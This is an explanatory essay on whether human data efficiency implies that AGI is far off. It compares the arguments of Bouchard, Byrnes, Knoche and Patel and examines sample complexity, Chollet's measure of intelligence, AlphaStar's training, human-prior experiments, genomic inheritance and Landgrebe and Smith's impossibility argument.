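# Data-efficient general intelligence and the appeal to unknown future AI techniques

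## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Data efficiency, also known as sample efficiency, is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People do well by this measure. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours of practice, whereas companies that build self-driving cars train their software on records of millions of miles or more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of one system to learn and do the full range of human cognitive work as competently as people do. Writers on AI disagree about what the human advantage in data efficiency implies for AGI. Some infer that AGI is a long way off, some that a far better method remains to be discovered, and some that the advantage comes mostly from comparing people and machines unfairly.

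Yarrow Bouchard takes the first view in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025). Scaling means giving the same methods more data, more hardware and larger networks. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a program from the laboratory DeepMind that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating human games and then, by Bouchard's figure, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard's deliberately high estimate for a human professional is about 23 years of practice, which assumes 16 hours of play a day from birth to the age of 35. On these figures, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little new data, and that scaling does not provide this ability. Bouchard's companion piece, *Unsolved research problems on the road to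 AGI* (2025), lists data efficiency as one of six open research problems, along with hierarchical planning, continual learning (lasting learning from experience after deployment), learning from video, generalization and reliability.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, agrees with Bouchard about large language models (LLMs), the systems that now dominate the field. Developers train these networks to predict text, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Byrnes expects that LLMs will never become AGI, whatever developers add to them. But he thinks a much better learning method exists, because the human brain already runs one that nobody has worked out. He guesses that this method could need only one gaming graphics card for both training and use, based mainly on his estimate of how much calculation the brain performs and only a little on data efficiency. In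 2025 he said the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away, but insisted that nobody knows.

Around June 2026, Samuel Knoche published a reply to both. He argues that most of the gap comes from comparing a person who has spent two decades learning about the world with a network that starts from nothing, or a child who sees, hears and touches with a network that only reads. (He also estimates AlphaStar's self-play at about 13,300 years, which would cut Bouchard's ratio to a little under 600.) He attributes the rest of the gap to a few missing components that researchers already know in outline. Most of them require extra computation, so he doesn't expect AGI to be trained on a gaming card, but he also sees no reason to think AGI is far off.

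In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2026) rejects several of the same excuses for how much data models need. Even after allowing for evolution, sensory experience and brain size, he estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than current models. He still expects these models to earn a great deal, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

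### Five separate claims

Knoche at first described the conclusions of Bouchard and Byrnes as nearly opposite. Byrnes objected that the two sounded compatible to him, and Knoche rewrote the sentence to say that both think current algorithms lack something fundamental but differ over what that means for risk and timing. The mistake is easy to make because "AGI is coming" and "AGI is far away" each combine several claims, listed in the table, that can be true or false independently. In the fourth row, a paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a basic recipe.

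| Claim | Bouchard | Byrnes | Knoche |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine with human breadth and human data efficiency is possible in principle | Yes | Yes, since the brain does it | Yes |
| Present research is far from it | Yes, several basic problems remain | LLMs are; some obscure line of work may not be | No, a few algorithmic ideas are missing |
| Known methods can reach it | No | No | Largely, at a high cost in calculation |
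| An unknown method will arrive by some date | Nobody can know when, but AGI by the end of 2032 has a chance below 1 in 1,000 | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 | No wholly new paradigm is necessary |
| People may plan on its arrival | Unwise to build a life around it; preparation is a separate question | Prepare now, whatever the date | Begin safety work on the missing components early |

Someone can accept that a technique is possible and still refuse to predict when it will be found, as Bouchard does with learning from video. Bouchard argues that AGI must be able to see, and that as of November 2025 no model could learn from video in anything like the way LLMs learn from text. Bouchard grants that researchers will solve this eventually, "barring catastrophe", but explains in a note that nobody has any idea when, which is not to say that a solution within seven years is very unlikely. These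 views are consistent because the date of a discovery depends on people, money, luck and the difficulty of the search, as well as on what machines can do. Even a strong argument from the brain therefore bears only on whether a solution is possible.

The same distinction also weakens Bouchard's own forecast. A chance below 1 in 1,000 by the end of 2032 is a confident claim about dates, and "we have no idea when" cannot support it. Bouchard bases the number partly on the failings of published accounts of how today's systems could become AGI so soon. Those failings, if real, are evidence against the routes already described, but much weaker evidence against routes that nobody has described yet.

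Whether known methods suffice is a separate question, which Byrnes and Knoche have debated using the example of driving. Byrnes imagines letting any known general-purpose learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then giving it 30 hours of driving lessons. He is sure that it would not drive like a person. Knoche concedes that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gives about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing system, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a human from perhaps two years of varied real driving. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of how its surroundings respond and uses that model to plan. The enlarged version would need over 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. Both experiments are hypothetical, so the 60 per cent is a judgement. Two years is also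 far more driving than any pupil gets but far less than a pupil's whole life of seeing and moving, so the two men would still disagree about what counts as experience even if the system succeeded.

A forecast can also rely on two unknowns, one of which depends on the other. According to Patel, the AI laboratories plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. This would work only if AI systems can become able researchers while they still learn inefficiently, and can then find a method that no person has found. Patel treats the first step as an open question.

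### How the systems learn

An LLM is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers in those operations. Patel estimates that the largest current models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. Software splits text into tokens, which average a little less than a word each, and passes them to the network as numbers.

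Developers begin with random parameters. They feed the network a stretch of text, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that in fact followed, its error on that token, which engineers call the loss, is −ln *p*. The loss is 1.61 when *p* is 0.2, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when the network was certain and right. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. The training program moves every parameter a small step downhill:

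new value = old value − (step size × slope)

Then it takes the next batch of text and does the same again. This is pretraining, the first and broadest stage. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes making modern models as an industrial process in which simple update rules run for millions of steps, over billions of parameters and trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar and geography without anyone writing them in, because they help it predict text. Since each step is small, a single passage usually changes the network only slightly, and a skill takes many passages to build.

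Later stages have narrower aims. Developers train the model on worked examples by human experts, then use reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward. Patel suggests thinking of RL for LLMs as a way to produce training data. The model attempts a problem hundreds or thousands of times. A checker, such as a program that runs the model's code or compares its final answer with the correct one, identifies the successful attempts, and training then makes similar attempts more likely.

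The procedure needs some successes to start from. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. For a model that succeeds once in a billion tries, the chance is about one in a million, so there will almost certainly be no success to reward. Patel says this is why developers buy so many expert demonstrations. Data companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork, and he estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He points out that an educated person does not need 100 professors to learn one more programming language. This comparison is harder to explain away than the raw token counts, because both the person and the model have already had long training before they start on the new skill.

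Once training ends, developers normally fix the parameters. Every user then works with the same network, and nothing a user types changes it. This keeps costs down, because one set of parameters can serve millions of people at once, while lasting changes for each user would require storing separate data for each. It also protects old skills, which new training can damage because the same parameters serve many purposes. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. Developers who test a model for safety before release also want people to use the same model that passed.

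Bouchard uses AlphaStar to show the disadvantage of fixed parameters. The program is favoured in a best-of-five match played in one sitting, but a best-of-100 match over a month would favour the human, who could study the program's habits and adjust while it stayed the same. Some top players suspect that this is why AlphaStar's win rate levelled off in the top league, where it repeatedly met the same small pool of opponents. Bouchard reports this as anecdote, and it is a conjecture about one program, but the mechanism applies to any system whose parameters no longer change.

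LLMs can get around this through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from material in its prompt. The prompt changes the intermediate numbers that the network computes, and therefore its answers, but not its parameters. A current LLM can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example. Knoche takes this as evidence that a network with rich enough preparation can learn new things from very little data. But the learning lasts only as long as the material stays in the prompt. Developers can let a model keep notes and read them later, but *Continual Learning*, an essay from November 2025, argues that storage is not enough for learning, because a system that learns continually must also refine its internal representations and generalize from what it has stored. Knoche thinks that lasting changes to the parameters are not strictly necessary for fairly powerful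 systems, probably including ones that automate much office work. He also suspects that methods for making such changes are not far off, and that they would speed up progress.

### What counts as general intelligence

This section's working definition of AGI includes both learning tasks and carrying them out, two abilities that other definitions often separate. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by two criteria. The first is whether the system must be able to learn a task or must perform it from the start. The second is whether the tasks include anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important part of what humans can do.

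OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its experience and its priors, meaning what it brings to a task before seeing any data from it. A system that needed a million times as much experience as a person to do the work would still be AGI under OpenAI's definition, but its need for so much data would count against its intelligence under Chollet's.

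Bouchard defines AGI as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as a human does and as competently. This definition leans towards learning, which Bouchard takes to mean quick learning. Byrnes leans the same way. For him, AGI is about figuring out what one does not yet know, and his example of what existing AI cannot do is write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. The working definition requires that the system can learn but sets no limit on how much experience it may use, because such a limit would settle by definition whether general intelligence needs data efficiency.

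Goldfeder and colleagues would object to the word "general" in any definition that takes people as its measure. They argue that humans are good at the tasks evolution favoured and poor at most others. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player in history, plays far below a program that is fairly easy to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The counterargument is that no brain has enough of any of these. This disagreement matters little to the dispute over data efficiency, because all sides take human cognitive work as the yardstick. More usefully, Goldfeder and colleagues point out in the same paper that a definition based on performance needs an ever-growing list of tests, while one based on learning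 has an obvious quantity to measure, the speed at which a system adapts to a new task.

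## What data efficiency means and which comparisons with people are fair

Learning theorists measure data efficiency by a task's sample complexity, which is the number of examples a learner needs to bring its error below a given level with a given confidence.

Take a learner that must find the correct rule among *N* candidates. It looks at random examples and keeps any rule that fits them all. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction *ε* of the time survives *m* examples with a probability of at most (1 − *ε*)ᵐ. There are at most *N* such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most *N*(1 − *ε*)ᵐ. To push that chance below *δ*, this many examples are enough:

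*m* = (1/*ε*) × (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*))

With *ε* and *δ* both at 5 per cent and 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the answer is about 1,450 examples. If the learner can rule out all but 1,024 candidates before it starts, the answer is about 200. The learning procedure is the same in both cases, so the second learner looks about seven times as efficient only because it has a stronger prior.

Chollet designed his definition of intelligence to address this problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can make a system highly skilled at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. High skill is therefore poor evidence that a system could cope with a task nobody prepared it for.

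His formula scores a system over a chosen range of tasks. For each training sequence that would bring the system to a sufficient level of skill at a task, it divides the generalization difficulty, meaning how far the test departs from the training, by the sum of the system's priors and experience. It averages the results over those sequences, weights that average by the value of the skill, and then averages over the tasks. A system that reaches the same skill with half the combined priors and experience scores twice as high.

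Chollet expresses these quantities as lengths of computer programs. His measure of generalization difficulty uses the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training and the shortest program that passes the test. It is the length of the extra code needed to turn the first into the second, divided by the length of the second. If the first program already passes the test, the difficulty is 0. No procedure can find the shortest program for every problem, so nobody can use the formula to score a person or an LLM directly. Chollet offers it as a guide for research and for designing tests, and says that other definitions may be equally valid.

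Other papers are less willing to define intelligence as efficient skill learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that learning skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with being hard to satisfy by adding training data, but warns that a test built on one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

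The formula adds priors and experience together, which is useful for comparisons with people. Relabelling an LLM's pretraining as prior knowledge does not improve its score, and a teenager's childhood counts along with the driving lessons. Chollet excludes only assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that events have causes, because he considers them part of the intelligence he wants to measure. Knowledge about the world counts, and he wants tests to assume only what infants seem to know from birth. Following a theory in developmental psychology, he lists the knowledge that objects hold together and persist, the knowledge that some things are agents with goals, and a basic sense of number and space.

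Chollet admits that the line between knowledge and ways of learning is partly subjective. Much of the argument over data efficiency is about that line. People's advantage counts as intelligence if they inherit a better way of learning, but as a head start if they inherit knowledge.

### Four different amounts of data

"How much data does it need?" can refer to any of four amounts:

- the data a system needs when it starts with no training at all
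- the extra data a trained system needs for one more skill
- the examples a user has to put in the prompt
- the real experience a system has had, leaving out whatever it replayed or imagined

A comparison is unfair if it counts only a person's practice on a new task but includes the data a machine needs to learn the underlying skills. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations have not enabled AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with robots. The person's hours of practice add to decades of using hands. The AI systems have to learn much of what the person already knew about moving and gripping things from the millions of hours of demonstrations.

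Training on a large amount of data can also reduce the number of examples needed to learn something new later. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) observes that in-context learning seems to emerge only in models with very large training sets. An LLM that quickly learns a new notation from its prompt is therefore relying on the vast amount of text it was trained on, much as an adult relies on years of schooling.

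The fairest comparison is probably between how much extra data a person and a model need to learn one more skill, since both have already learned a great deal by then. Patel's evidence that models need far more than people comes mainly from job advertisements and the revenues of data companies. It shows that developers buy a great deal of expert work, which they would hardly do if a handful of examples were enough. But the evidence doesn't show the smallest amount that would have worked, and a model that has to satisfy millions of customers may need to reach a higher standard than one student.

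### Counting words

The most widely quoted ratios compare the number of words a person takes in with the number of tokens used to train a language model from scratch. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words over 18 years of 15 waking hours a day. Ten trillion training tokens are 50,000 times that number, and 100 trillion are 500,000 times. Patel's own ratio, "close to a million", is at the upper end. It requires about 200 trillion training tokens, which is within his range of tens to hundreds of trillions. He also treats words and tokens as equal, which makes the ratios slightly too high.

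The choice of person matters as much as the choice of model. Frank estimates that the people around a child produce at most about a million words a month and that a keen reader adds about 10 million a year, which gives up to 400 million words by the age of 20. In homes with little talk, a child may hear only 100,000 words a month.

| Person on reaching adulthood | Words | Ratio to 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion tokens |
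|---|---|---|---|
| Little talk at home, no reading (Frank) | 30 million | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| Patel's average | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Much talk and much reading (Frank) | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |

The first row deserves the most attention because, as Frank points out, a child who hears very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

None of these ratios strictly measures data efficiency, because that comparison requires both learners to reach the same level. A leading LLM can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on more subjects than anyone could study in a lifetime. The ratios don't show how much text it would have needed to match one adult in one language. Frank describes a similar problem with testing, where researchers tend to give LLMs complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still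 expects a gap under matched tests. Human adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for LLMs, despite having encountered far less language. In 2023 Frank also judged that models trained on human amounts of text could at best produce incoherent continuations. The breadth of what LLMs know is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Sight, sound and touch

Children learn from their senses as well as from words. They see a dog while someone says "dog", and Frank lists this among the possible reasons for their efficiency, along with inborn structure and the way adults simplify their speech and respond to the child. Patel estimates that the whole sensory stream up to adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If it is between 10 and 100 billion, a model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens has had only 100 to 10,000 times as much data. The ratios in the hundreds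 of thousands therefore depend on leaving out sensory data.

Knoche counts bits and gets a very different answer. He puts the output of a person's two eyes at about 12 million bits a second and the waking life of a 12-year-old at 200 million seconds, for a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. On these figures, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model. Knoche's estimate of the child's experience is more than a thousand times Patel's because there is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens. Much of what the eyes send also repeats, since a wall looks almost the same from one second to the next.

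Evidence from blind and deafblind people avoids the conversion problem. Byrnes, citing the figure from memory and noting that the calculation is controversial, says vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the sensory data that reaches the brain. He says people blind from birth are nonetheless as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that require sight, and that the same is true of deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. If people can lose nearly all of this data and remain about as intelligent, the quantity of data cannot be what makes them learn quickly. Byrnes also objects that anyone who counts what a person sees should count the images in a model's training data.

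This is a good reply to the claim that people need huge amounts of sensory data. But it does not restore the larger ratios, because a blind child still has much experience besides language. If Byrnes's 99 per cent and Knoche's bit count are both right, the other senses would still supply about a seventh as many bits as the text collection. A blind child can also reach for a thing, shake it and ask what it is, whereas a network in pretraining cannot choose which text comes next. Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites any study of how quickly blind or deafblind children learn, which would be more relevant than how intelligent they eventually become.

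### Taking knowledge away from people and giving it to machines

Experimenters can't remove what people learned in childhood, but they can design tasks where some of it doesn't help. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small browser game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. Players knew only that they should finish quickly and that the arrow keys controlled the figure. The researchers then made versions that hid or disrupted familiar cues but kept the same shortest route to the goal, and had a different group of 120 people play each of the main versions.

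| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unfamiliar sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
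| All of these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone took the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 players did when the objects were plain blocks. Decoys slowed people more than plain blocks did, so knowing what a spike is apparently helps less than assuming that anything that stands out is worth a visit. Players wandered almost at random when every visual cue about objects was hidden, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the average covers only those who finished, it probably understates the difficulty.

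This game was too large for the RL programs of the time, but Dubey and colleagues compared people with a program on a smaller one. People finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. After the researchers redrew it to remove familiar meanings, a second group took two minutes and 6,500 actions. An RL program that seeks out surprising situations needed about 4 million actions for either version. Redrawing the game therefore reduced people's advantage over the program from about 1,300 times fewer actions to about 600 times fewer.

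Knoche cites the experiment as evidence that human speed comes largely from priors. It shows that priors matter a great deal, but an elevenfold slowdown in the larger game is far smaller than a thousandfold lead. Knoche answers that even the hardest version left people with a lifetime of other knowledge. They could still see shapes, control a figure with the keys and expect things to fall. The experiment could not test how much of the remaining lead this knowledge explains.

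Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the reverse and gave a program some of what people know. Their program, EMPA, does not have to learn to see, because it receives a list of objects and their positions. Its designers built in the ideas that objects come in kinds, that some of them move by themselves or pursue goals, and that things happen when one object touches another. EMPA searches for a set of rules that explains what has happened so far, and ranks the candidates by Bayes's rule:

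probability of the rules, given the observations ∝ probability of the observations, given the rules × prior probability of the rules

It then plans moves that bring together kinds of objects it has not yet observed in contact, because those collisions are the most informative. It works out how to win by simulating the game under the best rules it has found.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They scored each player by multiplying the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step. A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, and one who wins only two in the same number of steps scores 0.0008. EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people, above or below, on 79 of the games. DDQN, a well-known deep RL program that learns from scratch, scored less than a hundredth of what people did on 67 games and less than a ten-thousandth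 on 22.

The size of the gap depended on how many levels one counted. In a puzzle game called Bait, DDQN won the first level as fast as people did, but it took 250,000 steps to win the first two levels and never won the other three. EMPA won all five in under 1,000 steps, as fast as the median person.

Readers of Knoche's essay disagreed about what this implies for deep learning. One objected that EMPA provides no evidence about deep learning because it is not a deep learning system. Another answered that if a known method of inference can learn as fast as people once it has good priors, much of the human advantage must come from the priors. Tsividis and colleagues caution that they did not intend DDQN as a rival account of human learning, because it has none of the background knowledge that people bring and its designers did not aim for the fastest possible learning.

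EMPA's priors were also unusually good. The program writes its rules in a language made for describing games of this type, so the correct rules, or something close to them, were always among the candidates. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ candidates, but about 125 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to single one out. Nobody has a comparable language for founding a company. By Chollet's standard EMPA also had an unfair advantage, because it was given the objects directly, while a person has to pick them out of a picture.

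EMPA needed planned exploration as well as priors. It failed badly on many games when the researchers replaced that exploration with random moves. The results therefore support the second reader only in part. A learner with good priors can learn simple games as fast as people do if it also explores and plans in ways that use those priors. The results do not show whether a neural network could acquire such priors from data.

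### AlphaStar, AlphaZero and practice that nobody else sees

AlphaStar produces the most extreme ratios, and secondary sources disagree about its training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes that training in detail but gives no total in years. Training began with 971,000 recorded human games of about ten minutes each, or 18.5 years of play. Imitating these games alone produced a program that outranked 84 per cent of human players.

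In the self-play stage that followed, twelve agents, each a separate learner, trained in parallel for 44 days. Each processed about 50,000 steps a second and went through its data twice, which suggests 25,000 new steps a second. A step covered about 0.37 seconds of the game, so each agent gained about 9,250 seconds of play per second of training. Over the 44 days, that comes to 1,100 years for each agent and about 13,400 years for all twelve. This agrees with Knoche's estimate. Even if all 50,000 steps were new, the total would be about 26,700 years, so these rates do not support Bouchard's 60,000. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives a much lower figure, up to 200 years for each agent, but it announced an earlier version that trained for 14 days and played only one of the game's three races.

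The ratio of agent practice to human practice varies just as widely. Knoche's ratio of a little under 600 compares the combined practice of all twelve agents with Bouchard's figure of 23 years for a professional. A single agent had about 50 times as much practice as the professional. If the professional has played for 10,000 hours, which is a little over a year, a single agent had nearly 1,000 times as much. Counting one agent is fairer in one respect, because people also learn from strong opponents and nobody adds the opponents' practice to theirs.

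Whichever ratio one prefers, it compares a player who already knows what walls, soldiers and ambushes are with a network that began with random parameters. Vinyals and colleagues found that the human games were critical to good performance. A program that explores without guidance is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. AlphaStar is good evidence that the RL methods of 2019 learned slowly from scratch, but weak evidence about how much practice a model with broad pretraining would need.

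Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count when comparing how much data AI and people need. He says that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, trained on 40 million games against itself. Someone might object that it needed only 100 games to learn the rules and could have simulated the other 39,999,900. Later programs, such as EfficientZero, do practise inside a learned model of the game. Byrnes replies that the 40 million would still be an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. A person who plays chess in his head or relives yesterday's embarrassment is paying little attention to the world, so mental practice mostly replaces real experience. Byrnes therefore considers methods that reuse or invent data valuable to engineers who are short of data, but largely irrelevant to comparisons between AI and people.

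*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) suggests that people may also replay experience offline, in dreams or in quiet wakefulness. Dreaming takes no time away from waking life, but eight hours of sleep extend a sixteen-hour day by at most half. To get as much practice from 100 games as from 40 million, the brain would have to run through events hundreds of thousands of times faster than they happen. One of Knoche's readers thought unconscious simulation might run orders of magnitude faster than real events. Byrnes found this implausible, and neither offered a measurement.

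The right count depends on the purpose. A company training a surgical robot needs to know how many real operations it must supply, and imagined ones cost it little more than electricity. Someone asking whether the brain has a better algorithm has reason to count the imagined practice too. But an imagined game uses computation without adding new data, so counting all 40 million games partly measures AlphaZero's compute efficiency.

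## Whether such a system is possible at all

The main argument that a machine could learn as widely and as quickly as a person is an existence proof, meaning that it infers that something can be done from an actual case of it. It has four premises:

- Human brains are generally intelligent and data-efficient.
- Brains are physical systems.
- A computer could carry out whatever processes in the brain make people intelligent.
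- People could find out what to build, and could build it at a cost they can afford.

If all four are true, data-efficient AGI is possible, but the argument does not show when it will arrive. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) recalls that Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. That prediction failed, although the brain was as good an existence proof then as it is now. The argument also does not supply a method, just as birds showed that flight was possible without showing anyone how to build an aeroplane. The right method could resemble today's neural networks or have little in common with them.

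The premise that brains are physical is the least disputed. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, describe themselves as strict materialists.

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that general intelligence requires a body, noting that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. If they are right, the brain proves only that embodied general intelligence is possible. But the examples can't establish that a body is necessary, because these agents also share features that intelligence may not require, such as breathing oxygen. The requirement would also be fairly easy to meet, because Fellous and colleagues count a simulated creature as embodied if it senses its surroundings and acts on them.

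### Evolution as earlier training

A more serious objection to the claim that brains are data-efficient is that a child inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. If most of the learning happened during that process, a child who masters a language from tens of millions of words does not prove that anything can learn that much from so little data.

Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to hold what a trained model holds. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, four times as much as needed.) A model with 5 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much as the genome. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections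 between nerve cells, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome, so evolution cannot have set them one by one, as pretraining sets parameters. Patel concludes that evolution supplied something more like the settings that govern how a network learns and the measures of error it learns to reduce. The equivalent of training the parameters would then happen within each lifetime.

This calculation limits how much information a child inherits, but not how much experience that information can replace. In the formula for sample complexity given earlier, halving the number of candidate rules saves (ln 2)/*ε* examples, or about 14 if the learner may be wrong 5 per cent of the time. If each of the genome's 6 billion bits halved the candidates, the total saving would be about 83 billion examples. No real genome halves the candidates with every bit, and nobody can convert these examples into words or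 tokens. Still, a small inheritance could replace a great deal of experience. Patel's point refutes the idea that people are born with something like a trained LLM, but they could still inherit a very strong prior.

Zador, a neuroscientist, thinks that much of animal behavior is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador argues that the genome is too small to list an animal's wiring, so it must contain compressed rules for producing it. He calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. The rules can also prepare an animal to learn. When a young rat first explores outside the nest, a map of the area forms in its brain. The tendency to form such maps is innate, but the rat has to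 learn their contents.

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. If he is right, engineers who look only for the brain's learning algorithm will miss much of the explanation of that behaviour. People are the hardest case for this view because, as he acknowledges, they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. They also quickly learn to do things that none of their distant ancestors did. Driving draws on sight and movement, which are ancient, but it is harder to name an ancient skill that would help someone learn a programming language. Much of what people inherit must therefore help with learning in general.

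Researchers have begun to build artificial versions of the bottleneck. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, use artificial networks to study how a circuit with trillions of connections could arise from a comparatively simple genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes one type of model, in which a small network stands in for the genome and generates the connection strengths of a larger one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated through such a bottleneck solved two kinds of test problem more efficiently than networks trained directly, and coped better as the problems became harder. One was parity, which means telling whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. This is some evidence that compression can help, but parity is far simpler than learning to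 drive.

Humans may also inherit rewards from evolution. Patel reports that Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, thinks evolution's most important contribution is loss functions, the built-in measures of what to improve. Knoche gives curiosity as the best-supported example. Agent57, an RL program that earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that most earlier programs failed. This is evidence that the right rewards can make a task learnable, but a high final score doesn't show that the program learned from little practice. According to Knoche, Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the human advantage. Byrnes attributes it mostly to an undiscovered form of model-based RL, in which a system learns how the world responds and then plans or practises inside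 that model.

Engineers would have to rediscover whatever animals inherit from evolution. Knoche compares evolution to an outer training loop in which each animal's whole life is a single trial. Engineers could try to replace that loop by designing rewards by hand, by searching automatically, or by training systems to learn better. He expects simple drives such as curiosity to be easy to rediscover, and drives that evolution tuned to particular surroundings to take a lot of computation, though he doesn't estimate how much. *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes that artificial evolution has not reproduced nature's systematic discovery of powerful designs.

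Engineers have advantages over natural selection. They can calculate which way to adjust a parameter, whereas selection works only through survival and reproduction. They can study animals whose genes already encode an efficient learner. They also need to succeed only once, because software can be copied. The brain shows that less than a gigabyte of inherited information, with a living cell to read it, is enough to produce a learner that needs only one lifetime of experience, but not how hard it would be to find that information without evolution.

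### Whether a computer could do what a brain does

Landgrebe and Smith set out the fullest case that such a system is impossible in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and they defend it in their 2026 paper. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. They argue that if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce what it does. They regard a human being as a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium and behaves differently in different contexts. They say mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.

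The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round:

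(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

But a player who wins half the rounds loses about 5 per cent a round:

√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,000 on average, because a few win enormous sums, while the typical player has 52 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic in a way that machine learning can't handle. The usual guarantees that a trained system will keep working assume that the situations it meets will come from the same distribution as its training data. People and their surroundings constantly produce situations from outside that distribution, so success in training doesn't guarantee that the system will work later.

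The lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. Nobody can guarantee that a person will cope with a new situation, yet people often do. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Since they also hold that the brain is a material system, they have to explain why it can do this and a computer can't.

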